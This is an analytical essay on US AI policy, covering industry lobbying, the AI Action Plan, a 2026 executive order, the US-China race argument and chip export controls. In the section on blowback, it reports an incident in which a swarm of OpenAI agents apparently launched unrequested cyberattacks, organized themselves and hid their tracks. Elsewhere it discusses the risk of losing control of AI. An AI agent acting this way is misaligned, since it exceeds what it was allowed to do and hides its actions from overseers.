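In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on material used to train AI models.

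The copyright proposal is the most revealing, because the security agencies had little obvious stake in it. OpenAI would save money and avoid lawsuits, while authors and publishers would lose income. The proposal may have a real security rationale, since Chinese developers could train on the same books without paying, but it would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

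OpenAI's reply also openly proposed a trade. AI companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned, and in exchange the government would protect them from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Officials would have gained knowledge useful for security, and the companies would have gained freedom from state rules. The government later moved toward both parts of this trade. The Action Plan discouraged strict state laws in July 2025, and an executive order set up voluntary access to models in June 2026. But no public evidence connects these steps to each other or to OpenAI's offer, so the offer shows only that one company was willing to trade.

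In their submissions, the companies lobbied for similar policies on data centers and government purchasing but openly disagreed about chip exports. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, sided with Nvidia against the tighter export controls that Anthropic wanted. In a logroll, Nvidia might have accepted tighter controls in return for Anthropic's help with another project, but there is no sign of such a trade.

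### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks signed it with Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, so both the technology and the security sides of the administration endorsed the whole package. The table lists the plan's main items by who stood to gain and who would bear the burden.

| Item | Who stood to gain | Who would bear the cost |
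|---|---|---|
| Fewer federal rules and less funding for states with burdensome AI laws | Frontier AI companies and their investors | States, and people whom the rules would have protected |
| Faster permits for data centers and power supplies | Cloud companies, frontier AI companies and chip designers | People who live nearby |
| More government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon | AI companies, new defense firms and the Pentagon | Taxpayers, and perhaps older contractors |
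| Exports of complete American AI packages | Chip designers and cloud companies | Officials who fear that the chips will reach China |
| Stricter enforcement of chip controls | Export-control offices and companies that favor the controls, such as Anthropic | Nvidia and other exporters |

In the first three rows, most of the burden falls on people outside the alleged coalition. A government can adopt such items simply because organized groups want them and nobody powerful objects. In each of the last two rows, one member of the alleged coalition is made worse off while another benefits. One could conclude that the security officials accepted more exports in return for stricter enforcement.

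That would still be closer to a compromise than a logroll, because both items concern who may buy American chips. The White House may also have wanted both for its own reasons. Phenomenal World argues that exports were also emphasized because the old consensus, which put national security ahead of sales, was breaking down as technology companies reached the limits of what they could earn under the chip controls. If so, the exporters were winning an argument against the security officials. The plan offers something to nearly every group, as a logrolled package would, but the public evidence supports only the claim that the groups lobbied in parallel.

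To change that grade, an investigator would need to find a group that dropped an objection. For example, an official might have opposed the export program in an early draft, then approved it after the White House promised more money for enforcement. The drafts and comments that would show this are not public.

### The campaign against California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

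National politicians already knew the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often linked light regulation to American values and the national lead in technology. Several senators then took up the theme. They may have learned it from the witnesses or invited witnesses who shared their views. By May 2025 both parties were using it. At a Senate hearing cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

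It is less clear that the argument defeated SB 1047. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He also had ordinary reasons to avoid upsetting an industry that employs many Californians and pays a lot of tax.

There is no evidence of a trade in this case. Part of the industry used a national-security argument against the bill, but the security agencies do not appear to have campaigned against it, and they gained nothing obvious from its defeat. The industry was also divided. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

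### The postponed order of May 2026

Reporters covered the bargaining over a federal order on AI safety in unusual detail. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company had declined to release it publicly. Under the leaked draft described in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would lead classified tests to decide which models were advanced enough to qualify. The draft also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

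The sharpest conflict during the drafting was inside the government. According to The Daily Record (2026), some officials wanted to give the intelligence agencies more responsibility and sideline the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was already testing models. Tech Policy Press describes the draft's outcome as "spies, not scientists". The NSA would do the testing, while civilian offices would help decide which models to test.

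Two frontier AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated support for voluntary testing, Kahn reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). But technology companies objected to the length of the review and pushed to cut it from 90 days to 14, according to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Their concern had some substance. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months.

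The White House invited company leaders to a May 21 signing ceremony, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called President Trump that morning and warned that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow the United States in its race with China. Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

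Accounts differ over who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that both helped persuade the White House. Musk replied that Trump had called him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's conversation. An Axios source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

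Trump signed a revised order on June 2. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks secured a 30-day review and a voluntary system, and had pushed for a ban on mandatory licensing. But the leaked May draft was already voluntary and already ruled out licensing. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The review had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce had joined the list of officials to consult. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also calls the texts nearly identical. The cancellation therefore gained the industry little beyond a review that was 60 days shorter.

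The NSA kept its role, and the Treasury got a new center for finding and fixing software flaws. CAISI got no role, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Even so, the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising the administration's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

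A logroll would have required one of these groups to concede something on another issue. The change from 90 days to 30 was a compromise with companies that had asked for 14. The intelligence agencies were competing mainly with the Commerce Department, and there is no sign that they offered the companies anything in return for support.

One detail looks more like a favor, though there is no evidence that it was part of a trade. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek AI regulation in the states, even though an earlier order threatened states that passed unwelcome AI laws. OpenAI also supported the federal order. It may have done so in return for the permission, but Semafor's sources did not connect the two, and OpenAI could have wanted both the order and state regulation.

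Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the cancellation to personal access to the president. If they are right, the groups had less need to bargain with one another, because whoever reached Trump last could get what they wanted. That would be closer to Snyder's unitary system than to his cartelized one.

The delay may not have helped the companies either. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without a settled process, officials would still demand access to models, but privately and on terms that varied by case. The White House had reportedly done something similar already, when it blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

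### Could one industry have captured the policy by itself?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over the officials who regulate it that they serve its interests instead of the public's. It is a simpler explanation than logrolling because it requires only one organized group and no exchange of support.

Capture explains the campaign against SB 1047 at least as well as Snyder's theory does, and it also accounts for OpenAI's copyright proposal and the Action Plan's pressure on the states. In each case the companies stood to gain, outsiders stood to lose, and nobody needed the security agencies' support. The industry had plenty of influence. Transformer reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his advisers came from technology investing. The six gifts were only about 2.5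 percent of the $239 million fund, so the advisers probably mattered more.

A more careful version of the capture argument would treat the industry as several rival factions. The groups around Biden's policy included Schmidt's think tank, CSET, RAND and Anthropic, and many of them favored denying chips to China. Trump's advisers had closer ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and several preferred to spread American technology abroad. Both administrations said they were trying to beat China. Since they used the same argument to justify opposite chip policies, the change probably had more to do with who held office than with new information about China.

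But capture cannot easily explain the chip controls of October 2022, which cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets. It also doesn't explain why the White House restricted access to Mythos, or why the NSA kept its role in the June order after the industry's most influential allies intervened. On these questions, security officials had their own aims and enough power to pursue them. Logrolling could explain how these officials coexist with a deregulated industry, but only if each side had accepted the other's projects to get its own. Outside the CHIPS Act, the companies mostly resisted the restrictions they disliked and gave the security agencies no visible support in return for lighter regulation.

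## Is the case for racing China on AI a myth?

The main argument for racing China on AI is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that the first country to reach that stage could dominate the rest for good. Evidence from 2026 makes rapid self-improvement more plausible, but there is far less evidence that the resulting lead would last, or that China is trying to win the same race.

### AI versions of Snyder's myths

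Most arguments for AI dominance match a myth on Snyder's list. The table gives an example of each. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes Schumer and Hegseth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes Aschenbrenner. Transformer's article quotes Sacks, and Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) quotes Amodei. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human.

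| Snyder's myth | AI version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gains accumulate | The first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance | Leopold Aschenbrenner: it "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" |
| Losses spread like falling dominoes | A country that loses ground in AI loses it everywhere else | Senator Chuck Schumer: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" |
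| The attacker has the advantage | The military that adopts AI fastest will win | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth: "speed wins" |
| The rival is a paper tiger | The United States can hold China back cheaply | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" |
| Other countries join the stronger side | Countries will choose the leader's technology and then its side | David Sacks: winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack" |

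The match is inexact in places. Amodei wants to deny chips to China because he thinks it is a serious competitor, and he does not promise that the policy will be cheap. Sacks is stating a goal more than making a prediction, though it makes sense only if many countries can be persuaded to choose American products.

The speakers also mean different things by winning. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe a race toward extremely powerful AI, Sacks describes a contest for customers, and Hegseth focuses on how quickly the armed forces adopt the technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

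These views lead to opposite policies on chips. If superintelligence decides the contest, every advanced chip sold to China helps the rival, but if market share decides it, every chip withheld gives a customer to a Chinese manufacturer. People on both sides can still say that America must win the race, so that phrase could hold together a coalition with incompatible programs, or it could just be vague language that many people find useful.

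### The argument for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay starts from the possibility that AI will take over the work of AI researchers. Better AI would then build still better AI, and years of progress might happen in months. The first country to go through this process could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this possibility as a separate premise in the case for racing, because the case fails if AI cannot provide such an advantage.

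Aschenbrenner also defends racing on safety grounds. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safer and still be in front, but a country a month ahead could not. He hoped that Washington would use its lead to set up an international safety regime.

He also feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. If so, losing this race would be worse than losing a colony or a market, because the losers might never recover. Someone who believes this will make large sacrifices to reduce even a small risk.

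Amodei begins by assuming that somebody will build the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a developer who holds back either deprives people of AI's benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. In 2024 he proposed an "entente", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic. Countries that refused would face a stronger, AI-equipped alliance. Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues.

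The danger has also become less hypothetical. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software, proved that AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He has an obvious interest in describing his company's product as powerful, but the government reportedly reached a similar view when it stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

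Many researchers took rapid self-improvement seriously even before this. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance of an explosion in technical progress, in which progress could become more than ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing humans at most tasks.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The most important new evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. Its researchers studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

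*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

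The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

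METR's findings support one premise of the case for racing China, that AI can speed up its own development. They do not show who would keep the advantage, because the study covered one American company and did not measure Chinese progress. The findings also strengthen the case for slowing down, because if AI can improve itself quickly, racing becomes more dangerous even as winning becomes more valuable. In September, Amodei had already given the sudden speed of AI progress as one of his reasons for wanting to slow it.

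### Would a lead last?

If AI research speeds up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind and still face a much larger gap in ability. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches every level of AI six months after an American one. If research becomes twice as fast, that delay represents a year of progress at the old pace, and at ten times the speed it represents five years.

But the Chinese laboratory still reaches each level six months later. The American advantage becomes permanent only if the United States uses those months to stop China from catching up, or if something else lengthens the delay. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Advocates of racing seldom say which of these they have in mind.

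If AI systems do most of the research, a country with few chips can run few of them, so it might fall further behind each year. The chip controls would then matter more than they did when humans did most of the research.

Arbel and Tokson reply that knowledge about AI spreads quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers.

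They acknowledge two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the smallest circuits on chips. The second exception matters a good deal because makers of the most advanced AI chips use those machines. Ideas about AI may leak even if the ability to manufacture chips does not, so how long an American lead could last depends partly on whether ideas or chip manufacturing limits progress.

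Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would keep compounding for long, since each further gain tends to require a larger increase in computing power than the last. METR's finding, published six months after their article, is some evidence against an early slowdown, but not about what happens after the next year.

An article for the Lowy Institute compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. It argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow an American breakthrough unless the advantage is decisive immediately. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union built one. The comparison is imperfect, because a superintelligence might also be able to sabotage a rival's work. But anyone who expects lasting dominance should explain why a monopoly on superintelligence would be easier to keep.

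### Markets, chip controls and allies

The domino claim is the weakest of the group, at least for AI models. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but someone who uses a Chinese model gains little when others use it too. Arbel and Tokson point out that users also care about price, speed and reliability, and often switch. So losing customers in one country does not make it much harder to win customers in the next, or to win back the ones who left. Chips may be different, since rewriting software for another manufacturer's chips is expensive.

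The claim that the United States can hold China back is partly true. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it makes little sense for them to rely entirely on scale. But export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop more efficient models and their own chips. Amodei himself has asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers in other countries, which suggests that China is getting around the controls.

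Snyder would expect other countries to resist a state that became too powerful. In 2025, allies objected to American chip policy, while Gulf states signed deals. Both reactions are consistent with governments wanting American technology but not wanting to depend on American permission. Buying chips from a country is also a much smaller commitment than taking its side in a war.

### The case that the race is a fiction

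Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, though he does not deny that the two countries compete in AI. He traces the claim almost entirely to people associated with the United States.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar argument, that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the real race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. If that is right, speeding up American companies to beat China mostly intensifies their competition with one another.

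Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. Chinese leaders who hear that America is seeking global dominance may decide they have to race. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai held just as the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening sentence, about a race for dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

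Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would be dangerous even if superintelligence were possible. The United States might lose. The race might also lead to war, because governments would struggle to judge each other's AI and might fear a sudden shift in power. Worst of all, hurried developers might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

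They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. China might attack before the United States built superintelligence, and an American monopoly on it could help a dictator in the United States.

Suppose that Chinese dominance and losing control of AI would be equally bad. If racing cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 20 percent to 10 percent but raised the chance of losing control from 5 percent to 20 percent, it would make the world more dangerous. Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that racing makes losing control more likely, because he expects a lead to create time for safety work. But that depends largely on how China responds. If China speeds up too, the lead may not grow at all, and both countries will have less time for safety work.

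Rendall and colleagues are only half right to compare the technology industry to earlier groups that used privileged information to exaggerate foreign threats. During the missile gap, the Air Force had secret information about the Soviet Union. AI companies know far more than outsiders about their own models but have no special knowledge of Chinese leaders' intentions.

AI firms' own models still matter to the argument, because the case for racing depends on what AI can soon do. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help competitors, is believable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment, much as Americans in the 1950s had to rely on officials who had seen the intelligence. However, METR does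 not sell AI models, whereas the Air Force stood to gain from its estimates.

### China's plans and spending

China wants to be one of the world's leaders in AI, and in 2017 its government published a plan to become one by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that at a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. He also warned of unprecedented risks. These statements are good evidence of strategic competition, but they do not mention a race to superintelligence.

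Later policy is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI across industries, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and an aging population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may not refer to a machine that surpasses people.

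American companies also appear to spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. The Chinese AI company Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centers. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have meant government spending, which is hard to check, but the claim is very unlikely to be true of private spending.

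There is some evidence on the other side. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI, and Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States over security concerns. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Still, Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI on the American model would need.

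It is harder to tell whether China's restraint is a choice. Some of its leading scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they may see larger language models as the wrong approach. But a shortage of chips would also lead to modest plans. If the shortage is the main reason, China might start racing once it had enough chips, and Americans could infer little about its future behavior from what it does now. In that case, supporters of chip controls could reasonably say the controls are working.

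China's latest official response is mostly about American power. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan reports that researchers quoted by the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Neither the ministry nor the researchers announced a Chinese bid for superintelligence, but their replies show how easily American statements about the race can make Chinese observers suspicious.

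China could also threaten the United States without trying to win the race. A country six months behind might still obtain a model like Mythos and use it to attack foreign computer networks. American officials would have reason to prepare for this even if every Chinese plan were sincere. The threat would justify better defenses and perhaps chip controls, but would not by itself show that America must reach superintelligence first.

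### False, self-serving or insincere?

Critics of the race often conflate three accusations: that a claim is false, that it benefits the person making it, and that the person does not believe it. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a fire alarm company profits when people fear fires, but fires do happen, and its managers may fear them too.

Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" served OpenAI's interests, and nothing in China's known plans supports it. An official dismissed the claim as a sales pitch, but the official was judging Altman's motives from the outside, and Altman may have believed what he said.

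Aschenbrenner's hedge fund invests in energy companies, chips and data centers, so he profits if people act on his advice. The investments also suggest that he believes his own forecast that AI will grow quickly. But the fund could do very well even if China posed no danger, so the investments are little evidence of whether he believes it does.

Amodei is a harder case. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in first place may have less to lose from a slower race. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed out in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A policy that denied chips to their developers would help Anthropic's business.

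There is also good evidence that Amodei believes AI is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he points to research on AI's risks that he took part in by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. People's claims are more likely to be sincere if they made them before they had money at stake. METR's finding, which came two months after his September essay, also supports his claim that progress had sped up, so he appears to have been right and sincere about that, whatever his company stood to gain.

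Amodei's long record of worrying about AI does not settle whether he is right about China, because a person can be an expert on one danger and guess about another. Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also affect who wins wars. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these unimportant.

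Sincere belief is compatible with Snyder's theory, because the self-defeating bargain works best when its members really do underestimate the harm it will do. Proof that they were sincere would count against the charge that they deliberately exaggerated the threat, but it would not rule out a coalition or show that its policy was wise.

### Is blowback visible?

Blowback would be easiest to see if the people who first promoted the race tried to slow it down and others would not let them. Something like this happened on September 12, 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. In January, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he had considered one essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

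Puel gives two reasons for the change. One was the accelerating use of AI to build better AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had requested, organized themselves and hid their tracks. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal, and President Trump answered with a version of the companies' old argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Elliot Leavy endorsed Trump's line and cited the race as a reason to reject Amodei's plan.

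This resembles blowback, since company leaders now faced an argument that several of them had helped to spread. But no private documents show that company leaders used the argument before they believed it. And Trump dislikes regulation and might have refused without ever hearing about China, so his use of the slogan does not prove that it changed his mind.

Amodei had not abandoned the race either. In the same essay, he asked the United States to keep powerful chips from China, and he still wanted democracies to stay ahead. He argued that American companies could slow down if China could not easily catch up. That position is consistent, but it helps explain why the offer looked hostile to Beijing. In November he followed the offer with proposed principles for legislation, so the attempt to change course was continuing.

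Arbel and Tokson describe a broader way the belief could become hard to abandon. If each government reads the other's investments as preparation for a race, each investment becomes evidence that the race is real. People who at first doubted the story could then reasonably come to believe it. Outside observers would find it difficult to distinguish this situation from a rivalry that had been real all along.

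### If the danger is real

Realism offers a simpler explanation of American policy. The United States faces a powerful rival, AI can already help attack computer networks, and neither government can be sure what the other will do with it. Under these conditions, a cautious government would want to stay ahead even without a technology lobby. This can explain the chip controls of October 2022, the NSA's role in testing new models and the limits on access to Mythos.

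Realism has more trouble with the strongest version of the threat, that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the world. If officials expected this, they would presumably protect AI models as carefully as nuclear secrets and sell China no advanced chips. But Arbel and Tokson find that security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, and Washington has loosened its chip controls. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has matched the secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race.

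American behavior better fits the milder belief that AI is an important military and economic technology in which the United States would like to keep its lead. That belief justifies substantial government spending and some export controls. It gives much less support to removing safety rules, because a modest advantage would not be worth a serious risk of losing control of AI. Hegseth has argued that the military should accept the risk of imperfectly aligned AI (AI that may not do what people intend) because moving too slowly is riskier. His argument depends on the threat from China being more serious than the milder belief implies.

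A coalition can form even when the danger is real, as it could in 1950 with the Soviet threat. To tell whether the danger or a coalition is driving policy, one can look for policy changes that do not follow changes in the danger. The Trump administration's reversal of Biden's policy on chip sales looks like one. But the two administrations also disagreed about whether AGI was close, which could have caused the reversal without anyone trading favors.

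## Do the fights over chip exports and military use disprove the coalition?

The fights disprove the broadest version of the claim, in which chip designers, AI companies and security agencies all belong to one coalition that settles AI policy among its members. In the dispute over chip exports, each side has won by overruling the other, and there is no sign that the winners gave the losers anything in return for their consent. Smaller bargains are still possible.

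### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 controls covered chips above a certain level of performance, regardless of the Chinese buyer. Earlier controls had mostly singled out particular companies, such as the telecommunications firm Huawei. Nvidia could no longer sell its leading AI chips in China, so it designed versions that fell just below the limits. The table follows the history in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, made each decision in the table.

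| Date | What BIS did | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100 and H100 chips | Made the A800 and H800 for China |
| Late 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Announced the H20 and two other chips for China |
| Spring 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Announced a research center in Shanghai and planned further chips for China |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds | Said it hoped to sell more advanced chips too |

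The A800 and H800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. This was slow enough to satisfy the 2022 rules, but DeepSeek still used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS closed this gap by basing its limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. In 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. The global rules of January 2025, which President Trump withdrew, would have limited how much computing power most countries could buy, partly to stop China from getting computing power through those countries.

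Nvidia did not accept the chip export rules during these years. It kept redesigning its products around them and argued openly for changing them, as a firm on the losing side of a policy would.

The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. This was an exchange of favors between two governments rather than between technology firms and security agencies. Some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over security controls.

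### Permission to sell the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip released in 2023 and one generation behind the company's main Blackwell chips. In return, the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the approval, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

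BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a license for such a chip. In January 2026 it began to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set three conditions:

- The sale must not reduce the supply of chips available to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for obeying export rules, including screening its own customers.
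- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

The laboratory test also gave the government a way to collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law forbids fees for licenses. But the H200 is made in Taiwan, so a chip sent to the United States for testing incurs a 25 percent import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether either the tariff law or the ban on license fees allows this arrangement. The tariff exempts so many domestic uses that it may apply only to chips bound for other countries.

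Both sides said they were protecting national security. BIS said the sales would strengthen it, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also favored selling American chips to China. Anthropic wanted tighter controls because it thought computing power was one of the main things holding Chinese developers back. Many members of Congress agreed with Anthropic. According to the infrastructure company Introl's *The H200 Paradox*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for two years.

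The Chinese government then did much of what the American critics wanted. Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline carried in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there (*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). In July another official described the number shipped as very small (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Quaggin, 2026). Beijing let the first deliveries through in August, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the chips those companies could buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

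By contrast, BIS had been generous with licenses. Records released by a House committee show that it approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At a guessed price of about $30,000 each, that would be around 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed.

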